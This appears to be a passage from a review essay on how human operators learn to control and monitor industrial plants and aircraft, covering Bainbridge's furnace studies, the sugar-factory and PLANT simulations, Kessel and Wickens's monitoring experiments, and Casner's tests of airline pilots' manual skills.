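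She did not entirely reject equations and tables. When operators chose the size of an action, they usually stated the result without giving reasons, as they might if they had looked it up or used a formula. Sometimes, though, they calculated how an action would change the total and chose one with the effect they wanted.

An operator could hardly have done this job from a remembered table of complete situations. If each of the five furnaces had only six stages, there would be 7,776 combinations, even without counting the time left in the half-hour. He must often have met combinations he had never seen, and he could handle them by adding up what he knew about each furnace. He might still have remembered small tables, such as one of how much power each stage takes.

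Beishon, who directed the collection of the furnace data, had found a similar mixture in a man baking cakes in continuous ovens. Umbers reports that Beishon identified eight routines in the man's work. In one, the baker set an oven for currant cakes. He had to know from experience the right baking time and temperatures for each kind of cake, which is a good example of what Beishon meant by a look-up table in memory. In another, he corrected the settings when inspection showed faults in the cakes.

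But the ovenman also kept a mental list of events and jobs for the next half-hour to an hour, which he updated by a special scan of the situation. Bainbridge later wrote that a process operator Beishon studied planned up to an hour and a half ahead. So the same person can take his settings from a table and still plan well ahead.

### Bainbridge's disagreement with Rasmussen

Rasmussen also believed that skilled operators rely on routines, but he described the routines as parts of a sequence, which he compared to a ladder. On the way up, something alerts the operator, who then observes the plant, identifies its state and works out the consequences. On the way down, he defines a task, plans a procedure and carries it out. A novice has to go through every step, but a skilled operator takes short cuts, such as going straight from a familiar reading to an action.

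This fits the furnace task badly, because Bainbridge's operators did much of their thinking when the power was within limits and nothing alerted them. When they needed to act, they drew on what they had worked out earlier. In her 1998 chapter, Bainbridge argued that models built from a sequence of stages leave this out, and proposed a cycle in which the operator's picture guides what he does next and the result updates the picture. She also thought that Rasmussen's account reflected the repair technicians he had studied in detail, who worked on faulty instruments that did not change while they looked for the fault.

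They also disagreed about the word "skill". Rasmussen used it for only one of his three levels of behaviour, whereas Bainbridge used it for ability at any kind of task, including planning. In her view, a high-level decision can become automatic while the details still need thought. Someone who drives to work by the same route every day no longer plans the journey, but still has to respond to the traffic.

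Her criticism is stronger against the ladder than against the rest of Rasmussen's theory. Rasmussen said that skilled operators may start partway through the sequence or change its order, and the subconscious "process feel" in his theory does anticipate events. He proposed that a mismatch between the plant's behavior and this subconscious model's predictions alerts the conscious mind. The furnace transcripts give some reason to doubt that this alert is reliable. When power use changed significantly while an operator was busy with another part of the task, he often did not mention it until he had finished, and then spoke as if he had only just noticed. Operators also carried out planned actions that events had made unnecessary.

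### How far to believe what people say

Bainbridge had to assume that speech reflects thought without distorting it. *Verbal Reports as Data*, by Ericsson and Simon, supports this assumption within limits. They argued that people who think aloud report what they are attending to in short-term memory, and that this changes their thinking only if they are told to report things they would not otherwise attend to. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) were much more sceptical in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and are sometimes unaware that something has influenced their response.

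Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested whether thinking aloud changes performance. They compared how 24 students did on four kinds of problem when thinking aloud and when working in silence. Thinking aloud generally slowed the students down. It raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when they chose the better of two gambles, and lowered it by 14 when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It did not significantly change accuracy on anagrams or visual patterns. The result for gambles is a problem for Ericsson and Simon, because that task met their conditions. When students instead described their thoughts after finishing a problem, they forgot or invented some of them in all four tasks.

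The addition result is the more worrying one for the furnace study because the operators also had to hold partial results in memory. But they had several minutes between actions, so they had more time to talk without losing track.

Habit is a greater difficulty because, as Bainbridge acknowledged, people stop reporting decisions they have made many times in similar circumstances. An experienced operator who does not mention checking a furnace may have checked it without noticing. But this bias should make experienced operators seem to think less than beginners. They talked more about the future, so the difference in prediction is probably real.

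The routines are less certain than the predictions, because Bainbridge had to infer them. People rarely described their strategy, so she used trial and error to find the smallest set of conditions that would account for each switch between activities. Her main diagram comes from one melting-shop manager's transcript, and it would be more convincing if it had also predicted the order of events in a new one. Rasmussen found that he needed a model of the operator before he could make sense of transcripts from trained operators, and concluded that the transcripts could usually serve only as a guide to what an operator was doing.

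Even a perfect transcript could not have shown whether operators have a mental model of more complex dynamics, because halving the supply to a furnace simply halves the power it uses. To predict the total, an operator needs to know the timetable and do some arithmetic. He does not have to allow for heat that is still on its way, as people did with the water bath. Bainbridge accepted this limit of her data and pointed to Cooke's water-bath transcripts for evidence of such a model. Her experienced operators could work out the effect of combinations of stages they had not met before, which takes more than a memorised response, but they could have done so without knowing anything about what happens inside a furnace.

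## A simulated sugar factory and a simulated plant: good control without theory

The steel-furnace operators could usually say what they expected to happen. Experiments at Oxford suggested that people can learn to control a system without being able to say much about it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people run an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. Practice improved their control of the factory but not their answers to questions about it.

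On each turn, the person chose a workforce of between 100 and 1,200 and then saw how much sugar the factory had made. The aim was to keep output at 9,000 tons. Nobody told the participants that the factory followed this equation:

output = 2 × workforce − last output + random term

Output is in thousands of tons and workforce in hundreds of workers. The random term is −1, 0 or +1. Output stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons.

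Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons with 600 workers. Hiring 900 workers, which seems the natural choice for a target of 9,000 tons, would produce 12,000 tons (2 × 9 − 6 = 12). If the person keeps the workforce at 900, the next output is 6,000 tons (2 × 9 − 12 = 6). Apart from the random term, output will keep alternating between these two levels, so making one change and waiting, which worked with the water bath, does not work here. The right workforce, in hundreds, is halfway between the last output and the target, in thousands of tons. After 6,000 tons that would be 750 workers, so the person should hire 700 or 800 and get about 8,000 or 10,000 tons. Because of the random term, the experimenters counted anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target.

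Berry and Broadbent ran three experiments in which people completed a written questionnaire after the task. A typical question asked what the factory would make with 900 workers if it had just made 6,000 tons with 600. Practice significantly improved people's control but had no effect on their answers. Verbal instruction significantly improved their answers but had no effect on their control. Control did improve when people received the instruction and also had to think aloud as they worked. The instruction was therefore usable, but people seem not to have used it without prompting.

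Even after practice, most people were far from controlling the factory well. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, repeated the experiment with 38 students, who were on target in only about 9 of their second 30 turns. Someone who knew the halfway rule would have been on target in about 25. The sugar factory is therefore evidence about how beginners improve, and only indirectly about people with years of experience.

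### Remembering what worked

Broadbent and two colleagues suggested in 1986 that people learn such a task by building a look-up table in memory, and that they act on the entry most similar to the present situation. Beishon had already proposed a table like this for industrial operators.

In *The role of specific instances in controlling a dynamic system* (1995), Dienes and Fahey tested this idea. After people had practised running the factory, the experimenters described separate situations to them, such as an output of 8,000 tons with 400 workers, and asked what workforce would bring output to the target. People did no better than chance on situations they had not met during practice. They did better on situations they had previously handled correctly, and tended to give the same response again. They were less likely to repeat a response that had failed. A computer model of a look-up table,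 with one adjustable parameter, reproduced how well people did, how consistent they were and how fast they learned.

In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey later gave 20 volunteers two blocks of 40 turns. The number of turns on target rose from 8.2 in the first block to 13.0 in the second. The experimenters then showed them all 12 levels of output, one at a time. The volunteers chose a suitable workforce for 26% of the levels they had met and 7% of those they had not. They could also tell old levels from new ones somewhat better than chance, but recognising a level did not make them more likely to choose the right workforce for it. They seemed to know what to do without remembering that they had done it before. In a 1990 study that Dienes and Fahey cite, people with amnesia at first did as well on this kind of task as anyone else.

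This kind of learning was very narrow. In one study, practice on one task did not help people with a second task that had the same equation but a different story, even when the experimenters pointed out how the two were related. In another, people who had practiced giving their responses aloud could not use what they had learned when they had to type them.

A table like this would not help anyone notice a false reading. Suppose the factory has made 10,000 tons but the screen shows 6,000. A person with a table and a person who knows the equation might both hire 700 workers. The factory then makes about 2 × 7 − 10 = 4, or 4,000 tons, which the screen shows correctly. The person who knows the equation expected between 7,000 and 9,000 tons, so he can tell that one of the two readings was wrong. The person with the table looks up what to do after 4,000 tons. The screen was always right in the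 experiments, so they did not test whether either kind of knowledge helps people notice a false reading.

### Objections to the sugar factory results

Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the factory better tended to be worse at answering questions about it. This led to the idea that people have two kinds of learning, one conscious and one not, which interfere with each other. Buchner and colleagues, including Berry, had a simpler explanation. With 12 levels of output and 12 sizes of workforce, there are 144 possible steps from one output to the next, and each question was about one such step. People who control the factory well keep returning to the target, so they see fewer different steps than poor controllers do and can answer fewer questions.

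Their results partly supported this. In the second block, students who were on target more often had seen fewer different steps (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more steps answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of the questions about steps they had seen and 39% of the questions about steps they hadn't. But the correlation between control and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Buchner and colleagues point out that only one of Berry and Broadbent's ten correlations was significantly negative on its own.

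Seeing more of the system did not always help. In a second experiment with 81 students, about half had a different target in each block. They saw more steps than the students whose target stayed the same (39.5 versus 31.1 on average) but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 versus 9.7).

This reply weakens the case for two competing kinds of learning. It gives much less reason to think that people understood the factory, since someone who remembers separate steps has not worked out how they are related.

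People may also come to understand the factory some time after they learn to run it. Dienes and Fahey describe a 1989 study by Stanley and colleagues, who stopped people after every ten turns and asked them to give complete instructions for the task. Other people then tried to follow a transcript of these instructions. The instructions helped only if they came at least 40 turns after the original learner's own performance had suddenly improved. A questionnaire at the end of a short session could easily miss knowledge that develops this late.

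People may also learn a rule straight away if it is easy enough to see. Dienes and Fahey asked people to keep Ellis, a computer character, polite. On each turn the person chose how friendly to be, on a 12-step scale from Very Rude to Loving. In one version, Ellis was two steps less friendly than the person had just been, give or take one step. People worked out a rule and did well in situations they had not met before. In the other version, Ellis responded in the same way to the person's previous turn, and people relied on remembered cases instead. The best strategy in both versions was to be Friendly every time. A delay of one turn seems to have been enough to hide this strategy, and industrial processes usually have much longer delays.

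People's goals also affect how they learn. Geddes (1997), in *The Effects of Learning Goals on Implicit and Explicit Learning*, found that three learning goals led to three different ways of learning on Berry and Broadbent's version of the Ellis task. People who must hit a target from the first turn, as in the sugar factory, have little reason to experiment to find out how the system works.

### Teaching principles and procedures in PLANT

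The sugar factory's equation is arbitrary, so knowing about real factories would not help anyone guess it. In operator training, however, an instructor can explain how the plant works. Nancy Morris and William Rouse used a computer simulation called PLANT to test whether such explanations help. As Jelsma and Bijlstra describe it, fluid flows through a series of tanks connected by valves, and the operator tries to make as much of an unnamed product as possible while coping with failures such as a faulty valve.

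Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, divided people into four groups:

- minimal instructions only
- minimal instructions and principles, which described the dynamic relationships in the plant
- minimal instructions and procedures, which were guidelines for operating it
- minimal instructions, principles and procedures

Morris (1983), whose thesis *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* reports the experiment, adds that the last group also learned how the principles and procedures were related. That group should have had the best chance of applying the theory.

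Everyone then had to keep up production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. A written test at the end confirmed that the groups differed in what they knew, but the instructions made no difference to how much people produced. People given procedures controlled the plant more steadily, while the principles had no apparent effect on performance. No group was better than the others at diagnosing unfamiliar failures.

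This last result is the most surprising because, in Rasmussen's account, people need to understand the system when no stored rule fits, so the principles should have been most useful for unfamiliar failures. The principles may have helped too little for the experiment to detect. The written test makes it unlikely that people had failed to learn the material, but perhaps they could not apply it while keeping the plant running. Morris recommended helping operators use the knowledge they have, which fits this explanation and the effect of thinking aloud in the sugar factory.

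She also recommended putting effort into good procedures and being selective about including theory in training. Jelsma and Bijlstra similarly concluded, from research with PLANT and two simple fault-finding simulations, that traditional operator training overemphasized theory. They warned, though, that results from such simplified systems may not hold for real plants. In the experiment, procedures also did not help with unfamiliar failures any more than the principles did.

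### When people could use the theory

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983), David Kieras and Susan Bovair found a clear benefit from explaining how a device works. They built a small control panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. The aim was to make one light flash. Forty people learned ten procedures for doing this, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned them by rote.

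The other half first learned that the panel fired the phasers, a kind of energy weapon, on the starship *Enterprise* from *Star Trek*. Power flows from the ship to an energy booster, which feeds a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector connects one accumulator to the phasers, and that accumulator's button fires them. This group studied a diagram of the system and had to pass a quiz on it before learning the same procedures as the rote group.

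The group that had learned how the system worked took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, against 270 seconds for the rote group. The difference was greatest for the first procedures in which one accumulator had failed and the operator had to switch to the other, which took the rote group two to three times as long. But learning how the system worked had taken 19 minutes, and it saved less than 13 minutes over all ten procedures.

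The longer-term benefits were more impressive. Over three tests, the last a week later, people who knew how the system worked used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote group. Kieras and Bovair had also built unnecessary steps into some of the malfunction procedures. When the booster's light is off, for example, the phasers cannot fire, so setting the selector and pressing a button is pointless. After a week, people who knew the system left out such steps in 48% of the cases where this was possible, and the rote group did so in 16%.

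In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures on their own while thinking aloud. The five who had learned the system took an average of 7.4 actions to find their first working procedure, when the minimum was 7. Four of the other five took an average of 26 actions to find their first, which needs only 5. On the first run through the malfunctions, students who knew the system needed 9.2 actions per malfunction and the others needed 23.1. Some of the others thought the device was behaving randomly or that the experimenter was tricking them. But by the third run, the group that hadn't learned the system needed only 8.2 actions per malfunction, about as many as the first group had needed on its second.

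People did not always use what they knew about the system. In one malfunction the phasers were broken, but the light for the main accumulator was on. An operator who pressed the button and got no result could conclude that the phasers were at fault and that switching to the other accumulator would not help. In the test a week later, only 11% of those who had learned the system and 21% of the rote group handled this malfunction correctly. Most people tried the other accumulator anyway. They had apparently formed a general rule from the other malfunctions, and they followed it even though the lights and the diagram together showed that it could not work.

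The indicator lights in the second experiment were never faulty, but some students in both groups also suggested that they might be, including students who knew how the system worked.

Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps people only if it lets them infer what to do. This knowledge can be quite superficial. Their participants knew that accumulators store energy, but did not know, or need to know, how. Most people can use a telephone without knowing anything about the exchange, because the procedure is short and familiar.

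They also pointed out that experts are hard to judge because they usually have both a good understanding of a system and well-learned procedures, so it is easy to credit the understanding for skill that comes from the procedures. In one study in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions* (Kieras, 1985), electronics experts, many of them former military technicians, described equipment placed in front of them. Even they tended to say less about how the equipment worked inside than about how to operate it. Kieras thought this was partly due to the interview situation, so the experts may have known more than they said.

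### Rules that work on new faults

The procedures in PLANT were guidelines for operation. In 1977 Andrew Shepherd and his colleagues Marshall, Turner and Duncan studied rules for finding faults. They compared people who had learned theory, diagnostic rules or neither before practising diagnosis from a control panel. Those who had learned the rules did best on faults they had not practised.

In a later version of this training, which Shepherd describes in *Training Process Control Skills*, trainees learn usually five to ten rules of thumb and apply them systematically. One rule is to scan the display for the area where the disturbance begins. In a plant without pressurised systems or recycling loops, this is near the abnormal reading furthest upstream, because disturbances travel forward with the product. The next rule is to check whether the controllers in that area are working properly.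 If they are, and a vessel has a high level but a low flow in the pipe leaving it, that pipe is obstructed.

A trainee might face three vessels in a row, where the level in the second is high, little liquid is leaving it, and the level in the third is falling. The first vessel is normal, so the trouble begins at the second. Its controller has opened the outlet valve, as it should when the level is high. The trainee concludes that something is blocking the pipe between the second and third vessels, even if he has never seen a blockage there.

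People may not learn to diagnose in this way from practice alone. They may instead remember what the whole panel looks like for each fault, which does not help with a fault they have not seen. Shepherd therefore recommends hiding all the readings and making the trainee ask for each one, so that the instructor can see from the requests whether the trainee is following the rules. According to Shepherd, people trained to use the rules can deal with new faults, while people who rely on recognising patterns cannot. He gives no figures for this in the paper, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

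These rules are closer to an understanding of the process than the entries in a sugar factory table are. Trainees first learn how control loops work and how the plant's units are connected, because they need this knowledge to apply the rules. The rule about blockages also has a physical basis, even if the trainee never thinks about it. Someone can have general knowledge that works in new situations without being able to simulate the plant in their head.

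Such rules generally assume that the readings are correct. If a faulty gauge shows a high level in the second vessel, and the flow is low for some other reason, a trainee following the same rule will look for an obstruction that does not exist. To avoid this, he needs rules or knowledge about how instruments fail.

### Experience outside the laboratory

Laboratory experiments teach people either rules or theory, but people at work can learn both at once. Lancaster and Kolodner (1987), in *Problem Solving in a Natural Task as a Function of Experience*, studied three students on a two-year course for car mechanics. One was in his first quarter, another was beginning his second year, and the third was near the end of the second year and worked part-time as a mechanic. Each week an instructor set up a car with a fault, and the students tried to find the fault while thinking aloud. After they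 had all finished, the instructor demonstrated the best way to find it.

The beginner found one of the four faults he attempted, the second student three of six, and the most advanced student three of four. Lancaster and Kolodner found differences in three kinds of knowledge. The more experienced students knew more links between symptoms and possible faults, so they could consider more possibilities. They also knew more about causes. The beginner never considered that one system could affect another, whereas the advanced student knew that an electrical fault could stop the fuel supply. The advanced student also had a better procedure, which was to work out which system was at fault before looking for the faulty part.

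The beginner and the advanced student both correctly diagnosed a dead cell in a battery. The beginner measured 10 volts, knew that the battery had six cells of 2 volts each, and concluded that one must be dead. The advanced student first checked that the starter and the alternator were working normally, which left the battery as the only likely cause. The beginner would have wrongly reached the same conclusion if the alternator had failed to charge a good battery.

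The second student also relied on remembered cases. One week, the fault was a bad connection at the fuel pump's fuse. The next week's car had the same symptom, and he checked that fuse first, saying it was because of the previous case. This time the fault was in the ground wires from the car's computer, and he never found it.

The advanced student did not find the fault either. He worked through the fuel and electrical systems in a sensible order, ruled out the other causes he considered, and wrongly concluded that a solenoid in the fuel injection was bad. Lancaster and Kolodner quote his reasoning to show how well he understood the connections between systems, and it does show that, but elimination can find a fault only if the fault is on the list of possible causes.

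Some of the differences may be personal, because the study had only one student at each stage. The students were also taking a course, so we can't tell how much they learned from experience and how much from their teachers. But the study makes it harder to assume that an experienced person has only a causal model or only a stock of rules. The advanced student used links between symptoms and faults to decide where to look, and his knowledge of causes to judge what he found.

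### Why theory helped in some cases

Theory helped people most when it led almost directly to an action. Anyone who knows that the phasers get their energy from the selected accumulator, and that each accumulator has its own button, can see which controls to use. Someone who knows how the parts of PLANT affect one another still has to decide which valve to change and when, while the fluid keeps moving. Shepherd's rules help because their writers had already done much of that reasoning.

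How much theory helps also depends on whether people have practised what the test requires. The students who started without an explanation of the phaser panel soon caught up, because once they had found a procedure that worked, they no longer needed a reason for it. But people running the sugar factory did badly whenever they met a new situation, because they could draw only on their past responses. A test made up of familiar situations can therefore make theory look useless even when the same people would need it in new ones.

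But theory does not automatically help in a new situation. In PLANT, neither theory nor the operating procedures helped with unfamiliar failures, probably because the procedures were not designed for finding faults. A new fault is therefore a fair test of an operator's understanding only if the operator knows enough about the plant to work out what to do.

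## Watching an autopilot: whether people who have controlled a system by hand notice more

People who ran PLANT or the phaser panel worked the controls themselves, but most operators now monitor an automatic controller. In the late 1970s Kessel and Wickens, two psychologists at the University of Illinois, tested whether people monitor a system better if they have first controlled it by hand. They reported in *The Internal Model* that people with this experience do monitor better, and concluded that manual control gives them an internal model they can use later when monitoring.

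### A control stick that changes its behaviour

Eighteen male students took part. A target moved along a partly predictable path on a small screen, and a cursor had to follow it while random disturbances pushed the cursor about. The student steered the cursor with a joystick in the manual condition and watched a simulated autopilot steer it in the automatic condition.

From time to time, the cursor suddenly began to respond differently to the controls. The position of the stick partly set the cursor's speed and partly set how quickly that speed built up, and a number *a* fixed the balance between the two. Leaving out the disturbances, if someone holds the stick one unit to the right, the cursor's speed after t seconds is

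speed = (1 − a) + a × t.

Normally *a* was 0.3, so the cursor started at a speed of 0.7 and reached 1.3 after two seconds. In a "failure", *a* jumped to 0.9, so the cursor started at only 0.1 but reached 1.9 in the same time. If the person then centred the stick, the speed dropped to 0.6 in the normal system but only to 1.8 in the failed one. The failed cursor was slow to start and hard to stop, so a person had to move the stick back much earlier to keep it on target.

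Students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change, which restored the normal response. If they missed a change, the computer began to restore the normal response after six seconds. Each trial lasted two and a half minutes and contained four to six changes. The computer made a change only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise the cursor might have jumped and revealed the change.

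The experiment had two three-day sessions, each with a day of training and then two days of testing, with 15 trials per testing day. In ten of these trials, students also had to hold a second, unstable cursor steady with the left hand. One group steered in the first session and monitored in the second, another monitored first and then steered, and a third monitored in both.

### Faster and more accurate by hand

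Kessel and Wickens measured how quickly and how accurately students noticed the changes, with false alarms lowering the accuracy score. On their accuracy scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For a combined score, they multiplied accuracy by ten and subtracted the delay in seconds, so a student with an accuracy of 0.9 and a delay of three seconds would score 6.

In the first session, students who steered scored much higher than students who watched (F = 18.4). F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and chance alone would produce a value this high less than once in a thousand experiments. The students who steered were faster (F = 13.66) and more accurate. The second cursor made detection worse, especially for those who were steering, but they still did better than those who watched.

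Students who had steered for three days were then better at monitoring than students monitoring for the first time (F = 5.19, a value this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 20 experiments). Their extra time with the equipment does not seem to explain this advantage, because the group that monitored in both sessions did not improve from the first to the second.

Practice at monitoring helped much less with steering. Students who steered after three days of monitoring did better than beginners on the first day of testing, but the difference disappeared on the second day and was not significant overall.

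Kessel and Wickens attributed this to the information available in each condition. Someone who steers sees the cursor, feels what their hand is doing, and can connect the two. They can also test a suspicion by moving the stick. Someone who watches can't easily tell whether the autopilot or a disturbance caused a given cursor movement. A person who moves from steering to watching loses the feel of the stick but has already learned how the cursor responds to a known command, which someone who starts by watching has yet to learn.

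However, manual practice did not make up for no longer steering. In the second session, students who were steering still noticed changes better than those who had steered earlier and were now monitoring (F = 6.76).

### When the same people did both tasks

In an earlier experiment (Wickens and Kessel, 1977, *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*), five student pilots alternated between steering and watching. They noticed changes considerably faster when steering but were slightly less accurate. On the combined score, the advantage of steering was only about a fifth as large as in the later experiment with separate groups.

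Wickens and Kessel had predicted a larger gap between steering and monitoring when separate groups did the two tasks, because they expected people who did both to monitor better by using what they learned from steering. The gap was indeed larger with separate groups, but monitors did equally well in the two experiments. The gap grew because people who only steered did better than people who alternated.

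Kessel and Wickens therefore offered a new explanation. When someone adjusts to a failure, the screen can look almost normal even though they are working the stick quite differently. Other research had shown that people tend to trust sight over touch when the two conflict. People who alternated between monitoring and steering had learned to rely on the screen while monitoring. They may have kept relying on it while steering, and so made less use of the feel of the stick, which was more useful.

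This may be right, but if manual practice makes people better monitors, the student pilots who alternated should have monitored better than students who had never steered, and they did not. People may need several days of uninterrupted steering before it helps, or the comparison may be unreliable, because it is between five people in one experiment and groups of about six in another. The evidence that manual practice improves monitoring also comes from groups of this size.

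### An internal model or better cues

Kessel and Wickens took the benefit of manual practice as evidence that steering had given students an internal model of the system. But steering might only have taught them which visual cues to look for, such as a cursor that pauses and then overshoots the target. A person could recognise this pattern without being able to predict how the system would respond to anything else.

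The experiment cannot rule this out, because every failure was the same. On the training days, the students practised with both the normal and the failed system, and the experimenters demonstrated the change from one to the other, so the students were watching for something familiar. To show that the students had an internal model, the experimenters would have had to introduce a change that none of them had seen, such as a stick that moved the cursor half as far. Someone who knows how the cursor should respond ought to notice this too, but someone looking for hesitation and overshooting may not.

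The later results slightly favour the simpler explanation. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, again report that the skill of 18 people transferred from controlling to monitoring but not the other way. They also report that monitors with manual experience rely on different perceptual cues from monitors without it. An internal model might direct people to better cues, but the benefit could also come from the cues alone. In that case, an instructor might be able to teach the cues without putting trainees at the controls.

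How much people gain from the feel of the stick while steering is also uncertain. In the experiment with five student pilots, the pilots moved their hands faster after a failure and before they reported it, and many of the manual detections came within the first second or two. Wickens and Kessel concluded that the pilots were noticing their own corrections. *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's 2019 review of research on detecting failures, describes a more direct test, in which Kessel and Wickens compared a joystick that resisted the hand with a force of 520 grams to one with no resistance. They expected people to detect fewer failures with the second joystick, but this did not happen. People can still sense the position and movement of their hand without resistance, so the test weakens the explanation without refuting it.

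### When monitors notice more

At least one experiment favours automatic control. Gawron describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft without being able to see outside. They took longer to detect a failure in the direction they were controlling by hand than in one controlled by the autopilot, and they missed some failures under manual control but none under automatic control.

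The kind of failure may account for the difference. Wickens and Kessel, discussing a similar result that Ephrath had published earlier, pointed out that the failures in his study pushed the aircraft gradually off its path. The aircraft still responded to the controls as usual, so pilots did not have to change how they flew and could learn little through their hands. The pilots also had more to do than the students with the joystick. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it provides useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use them, but otherwise only adds to their work.

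In another set of experiments that Gawron reviews, people tracked a target and managed fuel while also looking after an engine. They detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they ran the engine task by hand and less than 40% when it was automated. Pilots detected less than 60% under automation. Manual control helped here even though people were busy, which suggests that they neglect what they do not have to operate. But the benefit came from being in control at the time, so these results do not show that past experience of control makes someone a better monitor.

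### Bainbridge's warning about the next generation

Kessel and Wickens tested the effect of three days of manual practice over the next three days. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge considered what happens over a working life. Her argument begins with the designer, who automates whatever he can and leaves the rest to the operator. The operator must then monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

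Bainbridge argued that watching an automatic system takes a good deal of skill. An operator cannot recognise a wrong temperature halfway through a batch without knowing what the temperature should be at that point. People also cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can handle, the operator cannot check each one as it is made and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall.

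Both jobs therefore require knowledge of the process, and Bainbridge gave two reasons why monitoring does not maintain it. People find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. They also build this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, so classroom theory without practical exercises won't replace it. In the early 1980s, most people monitoring automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported some concern that automation was "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

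She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where this was impossible. The training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. So the most reliable automated plants may need to spend the most on training, since their operators get the least practice. At one automated plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless a manager was there. She mentioned this to show how much skill matters to workers, but the operators were also getting the practice she argued they need.

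The argument combines claims that need different evidence. Kessel and Wickens's results support the claim that manual experience helps people monitor a system, at least in the short term. They don't show that the benefit fades without practice, or that people who have never controlled a system by hand can't learn to monitor it in some other way. Bainbridge raised the claim about later generations as a concern and gave no data on it.

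Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her argument to training, procedures and design. They think all three often fail because their designers imagine the work as simpler and more predictable than it is, and treat any departure from the plan as the worker's fault. In their view, systems work largely because people adapt to what the designers did not foresee. They would therefore start by asking workers what gets in their way, and are wary of training meant only to make people perform more uniformly.

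Hollnagel and Dekker's main recent example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Software that the pilots did not know about pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training. These pilots would not have learned that the software existed by flying more by hand. An operator with years of manual experience can still lack the knowledge of the automatic controller needed to monitor it. However, Hollnagel and Dekker present no new data and do not test whether operators lose skill or whether later generations have less of it.

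### Airline pilots without their automation

The best evidence here on loss of skill is *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), which tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and keeps track of the aircraft's position. All 16 had learned to fly and navigate without such aids early in their training.

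Casner and colleagues distinguished between controlling the aircraft by hand and the thinking that goes with it. They had reason to do so because of a 1971 study in which pilots trained to a good standard and then did not fly for four months. The pilots kept most of their ability to read the instruments and work the controls, but their memory for procedures, their mental calculations and their sense of where the aircraft was deteriorated significantly.

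Casner and colleagues found that the 747 pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact, although only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) turned off. During the arrival phase, the pilots strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases without these aids and 1 of 48 with full automation, a difference that was not significant. Their speed control was poorer when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they were more than 10 knots off in 12 of 32 cases. Bainbridge had expected physical skills to deteriorate without use, but these pilots' skills lasted better than her argument suggests.

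Navigation without the computer went much worse. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Fifteen tuned the radio beacon correctly and 15 flew to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the older equipment. They had trouble keeping their mental picture of the flight up to date, including where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

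The experimenters also gave the pilots false instrument readings after secretly disabling the system that would have warned them. One time they made the pilot's altimeter lag behind the true altitude, and another time they made his heading indicator wrong, while the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators stayed correct. Finally, they made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong in the same way. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

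| False reading | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Followed the false reading into trouble | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

"Trouble" here means leaving the assigned altitude or heading, or setting off the stall warning. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong, so their experience did help them doubt the display, but many kept following it. All 5 pilots who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude, as did 7 of the 11 who did check, some of whom may have checked too late.

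False airspeed was the hardest to handle, because the other airspeed indicators agreed with the false reading. A pilot can still estimate how fast the aircraft should be going from its engine power and the angle of its nose, which is the kind of prediction an internal model should provide. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only 5 increased thrust. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling readings did no better in any of the three cases. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines practise only a few familiar failures.

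It is less clear that automation caused these weaknesses. The experimenters did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who still navigated by hand, so some may never have been good at diagnosing false readings. The pilots also did not get the advice a real copilot would give.

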